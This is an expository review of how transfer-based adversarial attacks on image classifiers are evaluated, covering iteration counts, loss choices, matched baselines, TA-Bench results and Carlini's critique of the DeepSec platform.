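For targeted attacks, the usual mistake was to take too few steps. Researchers had found it extremely hard to make an unseen model predict one particular wrong label, and the best results came from methods that trained extra networks for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that simple attacks could do surprisingly well if run for longer. Earlier studies had typically stopped them after 20 iterations or fewer, a limit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge much faster.

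They tested every pairing of four networks as surrogate and victim, using 1,000 pictures and an L-infinity limit of 16 brightness levels. All the attacks combined momentum with the additions from DIM and TIM. They differed only in the loss:

- Cross-entropy is the usual loss, calculated from the probability of the target class.
- Po+Trip replaces it with a distance that makes the gradient grow as the attack approaches the target, and adds a term that pushes the picture away from its original class.
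- The logit loss is simply minus the target class's raw score, before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

| Loss | Victim | 20 iterations (%) | 100 iterations (%) | 300 iterations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121, from ResNet-50 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| Po+Trip | DenseNet-121, from ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Logit | DenseNet-121, from ResNet-50 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
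| Cross-entropy | Average of all 12 pairs | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Po+Trip | Average of all 12 pairs | 5.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Logit | Average of all 12 pairs | 8.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss has a success rate 2.4 points higher than cross-entropy after 20 iterations and 29.9 points higher after 300. A researcher who stopped at 20 would have little reason to prefer the logit loss. Even 300 iterations may not be enough, since the logit loss's success rate rose by 9 points between 100 and 300.

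Stopping early can also make an attack look better than it is. With several surrogates and a victim of similar design, Po+Trip had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 iterations (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%). By then, cross-entropy was so close to the logit loss (88.1%) in this easy setting that the test could no longer separate the two.

The target label matters just as much. When the target was the class the model ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%.

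Random resizing appears to be the reason more steps help here when they seemed to hurt I-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues found that resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps but can't aim them better at a particular class. Because the resizing changes at every iteration, the perturbation from a long run has to work on many versions of the picture.

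### Why the logit loss keeps improving

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to the size of its gradient. With respect to the target class's score, the gradient of cross-entropy is p − 1, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives the target. It is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and only −0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient of the logit loss is always −1, so the attack keeps increasing the target's score even when p is close to 1.

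This can't be the whole explanation, because a sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, and the momentum formula divides it out too. The size does matter if the code adds up gradients without dividing them first, as *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does in its algorithm. Large early gradients can then outweigh small later ones, so that the perturbation stops changing.

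Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, looked instead at the gap between the target class's score and those of competing classes. With cross-entropy, the gap grew quickly over the first few iterations and then stopped growing, as later steps lowered all these scores together. With the logit loss, the gap kept growing, which plausibly makes the perturbation more likely to work on a different network. Dividing all the scores by 20 before computing cross-entropy made them change much as they do with the logit loss.

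### Simple attacks against trained generators

Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit attack with TTP, which trains a separate image-generating network for every target class. They used ten target classes and tested two limits, with either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets as the surrogates:

| Limit (brightness levels) | Surrogates | Victim | TTP (%) | Logit attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
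| 16 | One | DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 75.9 |
| 16 | One | VGG-16 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| 16 | Four | DenseNet-121 | 92.9 | 99.4 |
| 16 | Four | VGG-16 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| 8 | One | DenseNet-121 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| 8 | One | VGG-16 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| 8 | Four | DenseNet-121 | 63.2 | 92.6 |
| 8 | Four | VGG-16 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

The trained generators do best only with one surrogate and the larger perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP does worse at the smaller limit because it relies on recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations.

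Which attack takes less compute depends on the number of pictures and targets. The logit attack took about three seconds per picture for 300 iterations. TTP has to train its generators first, but each generator can then produce perturbations for any number of pictures. That training is hard to justify for a few pictures and many possible targets, but TTP could well take less compute overall for millions of pictures and one target.

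### More iterations in later work, but still unequal costs

Later studies have mostly adopted the longer runs. Wang and colleagues use 300 iterations for targeted attacks, and so does *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* in its tests of combined attacks. Zeng and colleagues use 200, as a compromise between speed and convergence. Weng and colleagues describe the combination of momentum, smoothing and random resizing as the usual strong baseline for targeted attacks.

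Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can still use different amounts of compute. The Everywhere Attack cuts the picture into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and attacks the whole picture together with nine pictures that each contain one block. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the logit attack's average success over four victim models from 38.6% to 49.7%, but each iteration processes ten pictures instead of one. A matched baseline would average the logit attack's gradient over ten random resizings of the whole picture, so that the two attacks differed only in the use of blocks.

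A weak baseline also makes the improvement look larger. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, adding the Everywhere scheme raised cross-entropy's average success rate from 0.2% to 10.2%, a fiftyfold increase. The logit loss without the scheme already reached 7.7%, and CFM, which mixes in features from other images, reached 17.7%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that its fine-tuning method raised cross-entropy's success rate from 11.3% to 50.3% for one pair of networks. Two older fine-tuning methods had already reached 27.6% and 34.8% on that pair, so the gain was 15.5 points over the better of them, compared with 39 points over cross-entropy without fine-tuning.

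The same baseline can score very differently in different studies. For the logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Zhao and colleagues report 62.7% and Zeng and colleagues 61.9%, but Wang and colleagues report 22.8%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack reached its target on only 57.2% of pictures on ResNet-50 itself, which is very low for a white-box attack with 300 iterations. They used smaller pictures, and the network weights and auxiliary techniques may also have differed. A new attack that scored 40% in this transfer test would beat the logit attack by Wang and colleagues' figure but lose by the other two, so researchers proposing it need to rerun the baseline themselves.

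## Finding out which added component does the work

Suppose a new transfer attack changes a simple one in two ways. It uses a new loss, and it averages 20 gradients at each step instead of using one. Testing every combination gives these invented success rates:

| | One gradient per step | 20 gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 40% | 58% |
| New loss | 41% | 60% |

The new loss adds 1 point without averaging and 2 points with it, so averaging accounts for nearly all of the 20-point gain from 40% to 60%. A paper about the loss that compares only those two figures will seem to show that the loss adds all 20 points. The matched baseline for the new attack is the old loss with averaging over 20 gradients per step.

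Researchers usually check this with an ablation, removing one component at a time from the finished attack. That would work here, since removing the loss lowers the score by 2 points and removing the averaging lowers it by 19. But it fails when two components do the same job. Suppose the simple attack scores 40%, adding either component A or B raises the score to 55%, and adding both raises it to 56%. Removing either one from the full attack lowers the score by only 1 point, so neither seems to matter, although together they add 16. Adding them one at a time is no better, because the first one added gets credit for 15 of the 16 points. Testing all four combinations avoids the problem, but five components have 32 combinations.

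### More than 30 attacks under the same conditions

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how much added components help when the simple attack is already good. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, implements more than 30 transfer attacks and uses ten ImageNet classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each classifier takes a turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims.

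The main tests use 5,000 images that all the victims classify correctly, an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 100 iterations with steps of 1/255. Li and colleagues report the victims' accuracy, which starts at 100%, so an accuracy of 42% means the attack succeeded on 58% of the images.

### Three methods that lost to their matched baselines

VT, IR and TAIG all compute many gradients per step on altered versions of the picture. Each has its own explanation for why this helps:

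- VT (variance tuning) is the gradient correction in VMI-FGSM. It computes 20 gradients per step on noisy copies of the picture.
- IR randomly drops patches of the perturbation, as part of a loss that discourages different parts of the perturbation from interacting.
- TAIG replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, which it computes from copies of the picture at different brightness scales, with added noise.

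Li and colleagues built a baseline for each of three attack methods. Each baseline altered the image in the same way as its method and averaged the same number of gradients, but left out the method's other components. All three baselines beat their matching methods under both the L-infinity and the L2 limit, so altering the image and averaging the gradients probably account for most of the success of these attacks.

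For VT, some algebra makes the result less surprising. Let g be the gradient at the current picture and ḡ the average gradient over its noisy neighbours. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, the correction is ḡ − g, and the attack adds it to g. The sum is just ḡ, the plain average. (If the code takes the correction from the previous step instead, the terms cancel only approximately.)

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found the same problem in earlier comparisons of attacks that alter the input. Papers proposing Admix, the scale-invariant method and VT had used several copies of the picture per step for their own attacks but only one for DIM and TIM. When all five used the same number of copies, DIM, the earliest, beat the other four. TIM was consistently worse than DIM, and the paper that introduced TIM had not compared the two directly.

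The same study found that almost all the transfer attacks distorted the picture more noticeably than PGD did under the same L-infinity limit, according to five measures of visibility. Matching the number of gradients does not remove this difference. Some components may therefore help partly by using more of the permitted change.

### Better baselines at no extra cost

For their other tests, Li and colleagues first looked for the best simple attack by trying combinations of known input alterations and momentum methods. They allowed only one altered copy, and therefore one gradient, per step. The best combination adds random noise, drops half the patches of the perturbation, resizes the picture as DIM does, shifts it by up to three pixels, and uses a form of momentum.

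Averaged over all surrogates and victims, this combination reduced accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM. Both attacks take 100 steps and compute one gradient per step, so the 49-point improvement needs no extra gradients. Momentum alone accounts for little of it, since MI-FGSM reduced accuracy only to 87.64%.

The momentum method in the winning combination is called PI-FGSM, a name that other studies use for a different method. In TA-Bench, it uses the previous gradient to look ahead before each step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, PI-FGSM is a "patch-wise" attack that spreads any excess change at one pixel over its neighbours. The patch-wise attack beats MI-FGSM by 6.4 points in their published averages, while TA-Bench's PI-FGSM ties with MI-FGSM when used alone. A reader who confused the two would wrongly attribute the patch-wise attack's gain to momentum.

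### Gains that disappear over a stronger baseline

Li and colleagues then added more elaborate methods to both I-FGSM and the tuned combination. The four methods in this table are designed to disturb features inside the surrogate network, not just its final output. NAA, for example, estimates how much each internal unit contributes to the output and targets the important ones.

| Added method | Victim accuracy with I-FGSM (%) | Victim accuracy with the tuned combination (%) |
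|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58 | 42.42 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 |
| ILA++ | 79.85 | 41.50 |
| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 |
| TAP | 91.25 | 51.54 |

Adding NAA to I-FGSM lowers accuracy by 19 points, but adding it to the tuned combination raises accuracy by 0.18 points, a difference too small to matter. Li and colleagues report plain I-FGSM under the L2 limit in two places, with accuracies of 92.61% and 92.31%, so repeated results for one attack can differ by more than 0.18 points. With a limit of 16/255, NAA helps I-FGSM even more, reducing accuracy from 83.71% to 44.67%, but it still makes almost no difference to the tuned combination (22.93% against 22.73%).

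FIA goes from improving the attack by 11.5 points to making it 11.7 points worse. Most of the decline comes from newer surrogates. FIA raises the victims' accuracy by 2.5 points with ResNet-50, from 35.70% to 38.22%, but by 24 points with EfficientNetV2. A method designed for older networks may not suit newer ones, although FIA did improve I-FGSM on both.

The comparison somewhat favours the combination alone, because Li and colleagues chose it for doing best on these ten models. But they also tested 15 other victim models and got similar results: 52.65% for the combination alone, 53.48% with NAA and 62.92% with FIA. They also retuned the added methods for the new baseline, using 500 separate images to choose which internal layer to attack. The best layer often moved towards the end of the network. For NAA on DeiT-B, a vision transformer, it moved from the fourth block to the twelfth and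 last. Disturbing features that late is probably not very different from attacking the output directly, which would help explain why NAA adds so little.

A component's effect also depends on the perturbation limit. Adding ILA, the predecessor of ILA++, to the combination made no difference on the 15 extra victims at 8/255, but it reduced accuracy from 22.73% to 17.69% on the original models at 16/255. Two papers using different limits could therefore correctly report opposite findings about whether ILA helps a strong attack.

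### Additions that still helped

The largest average improvements to the tuned combination came from four additions:

- SGM gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which let signals bypass some of its layers.
- PNA ignores the part of the gradient that passes through a vision transformer's attention mechanism.
- SE treats the intermediate blocks of one network as if they were separate classifiers and attacks them together.
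- MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attack can draw a slightly different version of it at each step.

Some of these methods work only on certain networks, so averages over all ten surrogates would not be comparable. The next table gives the average accuracy of the 15 extra victims and compares each method with the baseline on the same surrogates.

| Added method | Surrogates | I-FGSM alone (%) | I-FGSM with the method (%) | Combination alone (%) | Combination with the method (%) |
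|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | 8 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 41.8 |
| PNA | 4 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 45.5 | 39.8 |
| SE | 4 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| MoreBayesian | 1 | 90.0 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 47.1 |

SGM, PNA and SE all help the strong attack more than they help the weak one. SE adds 3.6 points to the combination but less than a tenth of a point to I-FGSM, so a researcher who tested it only on I-FGSM would probably give up on it. I-FGSM fools so few of these victims that it may be too weak for a useful addition to show any effect. A weak baseline can therefore hide a component's benefit as well as exaggerate it.

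The averages for PNA and SE also obscure their results with ViT-B as the surrogate, where both made the combination worse, by 2 and 8 points. MoreBayesian's result needs some caution too, because its inventors also built TA-Bench and tested the method with only one surrogate, ResNet-50.

Other ways of retraining the surrogate had mixed results. LGV, which collects several versions of the surrogate during fine-tuning, improved the combination by 3.9 points on the nine main victims and by 1.6 points on the 15 extra ones. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, was the best retraining method with I-FGSM, reducing accuracy on the nine main victims from 87.79% to 47.49%. With the combination, RFA reduced accuracy to 43.00%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced it to 35.70%. DRA was less effective with the stronger optimiser (51.10% accuracy) than with I-FGSM (48.55%).

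But RFA was the best choice against three adversarially trained victims. Added to the combination, it reduced their accuracy to 86.37%, compared with 94.17% for the combination alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate and the victims sharing the same kind of training. An average over ordinary victims would not show this benefit.

### Trained generators

TA-Bench also compares the simple combination with networks trained to produce perturbations. Every attack uses ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The simple combination lowered average victim accuracy to 31.14%, while GAPF, the best generator, lowered it to 52.91%. TTP, the targeted generator discussed earlier, lowered it only to 77.92%.

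On older convolutional networks, the best generator, GAPF, performs about as well as the combination. It reduces VGG-19's accuracy to 6.20%, slightly better than the combination's 7.14%. On ViT-B, however, GAPF leaves accuracy at 85.76%, while the combination reduces it to 49.48%. A study that tested only older networks could have concluded that the two approaches were equally good.

The comparison measures attack success but not computation. The combination needs 100 gradients for every picture, while a trained generator needs one pass. Li and colleagues also used generators trained by other researchers and did not retrain them for these conditions. The small limit may also put TTP at a disadvantage, as it did in the comparison with the logit attack.

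### Surrogates and preprocessing

A component can help or hurt an attack depending on the surrogate. LinBP changes how gradients pass through a network's nonlinear units. When the surrogate was ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, adding LinBP to the combination reduced victim accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%, nearly the best result in the benchmark. When the surrogate was EfficientNetV2, adding it raised victim accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%, so the attack almost completely failed.

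The same problem affects the ranking of components. With I-FGSM, FIA beats NAA when the surrogate is ResNet-50 or VGG-19, but NAA beats FIA on each of the other eight surrogates. Many earlier papers tested only older networks like these two, so they would have ranked FIA above NAA, whereas a study that used newer networks would have ranked NAA higher.

The surrogate also matters for the simple combination alone. Victim accuracy ranges from 32.74% when the surrogate is ViT-B to 58.62% when it is Inception v3. This 26-point difference is larger than NAA's gain over I-FGSM. Switching to a better surrogate may therefore help an attacker more than adding a new component, so a fair comparison has to give the baseline the same choice of surrogates.

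Preprocessing has a smaller effect. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop a picture first, but many earlier studies only resized it or did neither. When Li and colleagues included each victim's usual preprocessing, average accuracy under I-FGSM from ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. This 1.6-point difference is larger than the gain from adding PNA or SE to I-FGSM on the 15 extra victims.

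### Which simple attack should be the baseline?

There are three common choices, and researchers disagree about which to use.

In *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use plain I-FGSM as the baseline for their benchmark, TAA-Bench (not to be confused with TA-Bench). They argue that I-FGSM gives other methods a common point of comparison because it was not designed for transfer. That makes it suitable for measuring the combined effect of all the components in a transfer attack, or for checking whether one component has any effect by itself. But they also treat beating I-FGSM as a sign of a more effective attack, which is very weak evidence. An attacker can improve on I-FGSM by 49 points without computing any more gradients, and in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues even one-step FGSM transferred better. Jin and colleagues provide code for ten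 attacks but no success rates, so their paper does not show how the choice of baseline affects a ranking.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses MI-FGSM as the default starting point for most families of attacks. MI-FGSM is a natural baseline for a new kind of momentum, and using it makes results easier to compare with older papers. But it is a weak baseline for a method that alters the input. In TA-Bench, its improvement over I-FGSM is less than a tenth of the tuned combination's.

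The third choice is the strongest combination of existing simple techniques, which best tests whether a new component would help an attacker who already knows the literature. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, a 2022 paper on targeted attacks, took this approach. It started with the best earlier method, which combined momentum, resizing and smoothing with the logit loss. It then improved that method with a newer form of resizing and either VT or the scale-invariant method, and used the result as its baseline.

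Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, went further and added a control for the component itself. Their attack, AITL, trains a network to choose four image transformations for each picture. They compared it with a fixed combination of existing transformations and with four transformations chosen at random. The three attacks used the same number of repetitions per step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average success rates were:

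| Attack | Six ordinary victims (%) | Eleven defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Fixed combination | 81.5 | 45.1 |
| Random choice | 86.0 | 44.8 |
| AITL | 92.8 | 61.0 |

AITL beats MI-FGSM by 49 points on the ordinary victim models. Choosing transformations at random accounts for 42 of those points, and learning which ones to use adds the other 7. On the defences, learning adds 16 points. The added complexity therefore improved results here, even against strong baselines. However, Yuan and colleagues trained the selector on success rates measured on 11 other models, and the baselines had no access to that information. None of these 11 models was among the victims, but a fairer baseline would use the same 11 to pick the best fixed combination of transformations.

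### Can a strong baseline hide a real effect?

One objection to strong baselines is saturation. If the baseline already succeeds on 95% of pictures, even a perfect component can add only 5 points. Yuan and colleagues' results show this effect. With one surrogate, AITL beat the fixed combination by 15.9 points on the defences. With four, the fixed combination was much stronger, at 78.7%, and AITL's lead shrank to 5.9 points.

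Measuring the share of remaining failures that a component removes mostly solves this problem. With one surrogate, the fixed combination failed on 54.9% of pictures, and AITL removed 29% of those failures. With four, it failed on 21.3% and AITL removed 28% of those, so by this measure AITL was about as useful with four surrogates as with one.

Saturation of this kind can't explain why NAA removed 21% of I-FGSM's failures but none of the tuned combination's. The combination still left victims with 42% accuracy, so there was plenty of room for improvement. SGM, by contrast, removed 6% of I-FGSM's failures and 16% of the combination's on the 15 extra victims.

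A more serious objection is that a component may work well with most attacks but clash with something in the chosen baseline. In TA-Bench, the scale-invariant method, which computes gradients on darkened copies of the picture, improved I-FGSM when used alone. It lowered the victim models' accuracy from 91.58% to 88.26%. Adding it to the tuned combination made the attack worse by less than a point, and adding Admix made it worse by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that dropping patches and rescaling together may alter the picture so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training data. They used default settings for these techniques, so gentler versions might have worked together.

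NAA might have a similar conflict with one of the combination's techniques. To find out, a researcher could remove the noise, patch-dropping, resizing and shifts one at a time, and test each version with and without NAA. If NAA helped again without patch-dropping, the two would either be alternatives or interfere with each other. An attacker would then have little reason to prefer NAA, since patch-dropping is much simpler, but NAA could still be worth studying to learn how networks share features.

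A sensible compromise is to test both the simple attack and the strong combination, each with and without the new component. The first pair of results shows whether the component has an effect of its own, and the second shows whether it adds anything to what attackers already have. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) comes close to this design. It uses accumulated past gradients to set the size of each change, and tests this both as a small modification to I-FGSM and PGD and as an addition to NCS, a much stronger recent attack. Most of its later comparisons use both MI-FGSM and NCS as baselines.

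### Matching computation is not enough

A baseline can use as many gradients as a new attack and still be a poor match. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, propose LI-Boost, which shifts the perturbation by a few pixels but leaves the image in place. It averages the gradients from several such shifts. They argue that perturbations transfer better if they still work after being shifted.

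Their first test of this idea changed two things at once. Success on other models rose as they allowed larger shifts, but the number of gradients per step also rose, from 9 for shifts of up to one pixel to 169 for shifts of up to six. Averaging more gradients could have produced some or all of the improvement. The final version of LI-Boost draws a fixed number of random shifts, so the size of the shifts can vary without changing the amount of computation.

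Suppose LI-Boost takes ten steps and averages 30 gradients in each, and its baseline is MI-FGSM run for 300 iterations. Both attacks would compute 300 gradients, but only LI-Boost would average them within each step. The extra iterations may not help the baseline, since Zhao and colleagues found that attacks of this type can transfer worse when run for longer. A closer match would be MI-FGSM with ten steps and 30 gradients per step, averaged over random shifts of the whole picture. The two attacks would then differ only in whether the picture moves along with the perturbation, which is the new part of LI-Boost.

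## Faulty code, mismatched samples and chance differences

A bug in the baseline's code can make a comparison misleading even when the attacks are tested under matching conditions. In 2019 a platform for comparing attacks and defences reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3. Another researcher attacked the same network with his own FGSM code and got 66%. Compared with the first figure, an attack that succeeded 60% of the time would have looked twice as good as FGSM, when it was worse.

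The platform is DeepSec, which *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes as the first uniform system of its kind. It has 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (NESA). The other researcher was Carlini, whose *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each.

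| Attack on MNIST | Success in DeepSec (%) | Success elsewhere (%) | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4 | 66 | Carlini's code, same network |
| JSMA, which changes only some of the pixels | 76 | 95 | The CleverHans library |
| I-FGSM | 75.6 | 100 | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4 | 100 | Earlier published work |

The last two comparisons are weaker than the first because networks differ, so a published 100% success rate may not carry over to DeepSec's network. Still, one would expect an iterative attack with a limit this large to reach 100% on an undefended network.

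DeepSec ranks the three gradient-sign attacks in the expected order but gets the gaps between them wrong, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the error. Repeating FGSM in small steps adds 45 points in DeepSec's figures and 34 in the other column.

### Why FGSM is a good test of the code

With most attacks, a low score could come from a bug or from poor settings, and it takes work to find out which. FGSM has almost nothing to tune, so if two implementations use the same network, images, labels and ε but produce clearly different adversarial images, at least one of them is wrong. The faults found this way, such as a wrong pixel scale or a gradient of the wrong quantity, would also weaken every iterative attack built on the same code.

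Comparing a score with published ones is only a rough check, since the networks are rarely the same. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes a much better one:

1. He copied the weights of DeepSec's network into a second software framework, TensorFlow, so that he could attack it with CleverHans.
2. He confirmed that the two copies made the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image.
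3. He ran CleverHans's FGSM on the copy, which misclassified 61% of the altered digits.
4. He saved those digits and gave them to DeepSec's original network, which also misclassified 61%.

The second step rules out a mistake in copying the network, and the fourth rules out a mistake in counting successes, which leaves the attack code as the source of the error. Carlini could not say what the bug was. He also doesn't explain why the draft gives 61% and the final version 66%, but both are about twice DeepSec's figure.

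Several other checks don't require a second library. At ε = 0, the attack should leave accuracy unchanged. At any other ε, every pixel with a non-zero gradient should move by exactly ε unless it reaches the limit of the brightness range. On a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the margin should fall by exactly ε‖w‖₁ before clipping. A researcher who has two implementations can also use both to attack a trivial input, such as a solid black image, and compare the results pixel by pixel.

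These checks don't test code that FGSM doesn't use, such as momentum or restarts. They work best on an undefended network, because a correct FGSM can score as badly as a broken one on a network that masks its gradients.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* argues for shared reference code on similar grounds, since a weak implementation of an attack can make a model appear robust. Its claim that high accuracy on a benchmark run with CleverHans means a robust model is too strong, because a correctly coded attack can still be weak. Results from different reference libraries also differ, sometimes by dozens of points, so checking against two is safer.

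Carlini's complaint was that good open-source versions of all these attacks already existed and Ling and colleagues had not compared their own with them.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Some of the settings printed in the DeepSec paper did not match its code. For example, DeepSec includes the one-step attack with a random start that Tramèr and colleagues introduced. Carlini notes in his draft that the settings for this attack on CIFAR-10 are ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 in the DeepSec paper, while the suggested settings in the code's instructions are ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

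In the formula from Tramèr and colleagues, α is the length of the random move and ε − α is the length of the gradient step. With the printed values, the gradient step has length zero, so someone who followed the paper literally would add only random noise. The other pair of values makes sense only if α is a fraction of ε, in which case half the limit goes to noise and half to the gradient.

According to the draft, the paper also omits the number of iterations for its gradient-based attacks. The code ran one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks with 5 rounds of search instead of the original 10, though Carlini expected this to make little difference.

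Carlini examined DeepSec's implementation of adversarial training with PGD. DeepSec trained on both clean and adversarial images, used a smaller network than the method calls for, and stopped after 20 passes over the data instead of 83. It then ranked PGD training below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. Carlini thinks these changes may explain the ranking.

### What DeepSec's authors replied

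DeepSec also has a design problem. It computed adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested each defended network on those same images. This is a transfer attack, but the paper describes the setting as white-box.

Carlini (2019) raised this on DeepSec's public code page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. A DeepSec author replied that the paper states, at the start of its second section, that the attacker knows the network but not the defence. He added that attacks adapted to each defence depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can guarantee that a given one is the best. He also pointed out that users can attack most of the defended networks directly by swapping in a different model file.

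The point about skill is true, but it doesn't justify skipping the simplest white-box test, which is to run the same attacks, unmodified, on the defended network's gradients. The author said the code could do this for most of the defences. Carlini replied that if the results concern only transfer, the abstract and conclusions should say so. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences hold up against white-box attacks.

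That exchange does not cover the FGSM figures. In the instructions published with the code, Ling and colleagues say they have "re-constructed" all of it for readability and adaptability. This could include repairs, but the instructions list no corrections to the code or the published tables. The *DEEPSEC* entry in ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to 21 May 2019 and shows 15 issues still open.

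### A weak attack scored on easy images

DeepSec's LLC and ILLC attacks are the one-step and iterative attacks towards the least likely class. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC 16.3%. Carlini notes in a draft that LLC succeeded more often than ILLC on every defended network but one.

The two percentages come from different sets of images. DeepSec tested a defence only on adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended network. ILLC had fooled that network on all 1,000 images, but LLC had fooled it on only 134. So LLC's 39% is about 52 images and ILLC's 16.3% is 163.

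The 134 images are also not a random sample. They are the ones on which a single step was enough, so they are probably easier to attack than the rest. An invented case shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are easy, and that the one-step attack fools the undefended network only on those:

| Attack | Successes on 100 easy images | Successes on 900 hard images | Rate by DeepSec's method | Successes out of 1,000 |
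|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40 | 0 | 40 of 100 = 40% | 40 |
| Iterative | 60 | 135 | 195 of 1,000 = 19.5% | 195 |

The iterative attack does better on the easy images and much better overall. Its reported rate is still less than half the other attack's, because it also produced hundreds of candidates from hard images, which lower its average.

The corrected count does not quite show that ILLC is the better attack, because nobody tested LLC's other 866 pictures on the defended network. LLC would catch up if 111 of them, or about 13%, caused errors. According to Carlini's draft, DeepSec measured accuracy even for targeted attacks, so any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, including mistakes the network would have made on the clean picture. The PGD-trained networks of Wong and colleagues misclassified 17.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If DeepSec's network had a similar error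 rate, such mistakes alone might have been enough for LLC to catch up, and they might also account for many of ILLC's 163 successes.

Carlini cites earlier work in which ILLC was the much stronger attack. But the attacks in that work had access to the network's gradients, and one-step attacks often transfer better than iterative ones. DeepSec's figures therefore don't support either ranking.

To compare two attacks fairly, a researcher would choose the images before running either attack, keep those that the defended network classifies correctly, and count every failed attack, including failures on the undefended network. A success rate that covers only images that fooled the surrogate can still be useful to an attacker who discards the others before trying the victim. In that case, the researcher needs to compare the attacks on images where both fooled the surrogate, and report how many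 images were discarded for each attack.

### Averages over different attackers

DeepSec also summarised each defence by its average accuracy across all the attacks. Suppose defence A keeps 90% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth, while defence B keeps 60% under all ten. A has the better average, 81% against 60%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth attack can defeat A every time.

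DeepSec's averages also mix different kinds of limit. Carlini works out that they describe an attacker who picks an L-infinity limit 50% of the time, an L2 limit 45% of the time and a limit on the number of changed pixels 5% of the time, and then picks a random attack of that kind. No real attacker would do this. Adding two more L2 attacks to the platform would change every defence's average, and perhaps the ranking, even though the defences hadn't changed.

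Most of the defences were designed for one kind of limit. PGD training on CIFAR-10, for example, is meant to resist L-infinity changes of less than 0.031. Each attack was also designed for one kind of limit, but DeepSec measured all of them by every distance. An attack designed to keep its L2 distance small may still change individual pixels a lot, so scoring it by its largest pixel change makes it look worse than it is.

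### Limits that allow a grey square

The limits were sometimes far too large. DeepSec used 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and went as high as 0.6 in one test. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey by setting every pixel to 0.5. A limit of 0.6 lets the attacker set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint version of any other picture. A network that answers "7" after an attacker has turned a 3 into a faint 7 has not made a mistake.

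An L-infinity limit is only useful if it is small enough that the correct label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an adversarial example. Above that size, good attacks all approach 100% success, and the remaining differences mean very little.

In the same test, which concerned methods that try to detect adversarial examples, the attacker on MNIST did worse with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. Carlini's draft attributes this to the use of FGSM, which can get weaker as the limit grows, as the two-pixel example showed. Larger FGSM steps are presumably also easier to detect. Searching over ε, as AttackBench does, avoids the problem.

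DeepSec also compared detection results at different false alarm rates. It adjusted each detector separately for each attack, and the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector that flags more clean pictures will usually catch more adversarial ones too, so an attack could look easy to detect only because the detector was set to flag more pictures.

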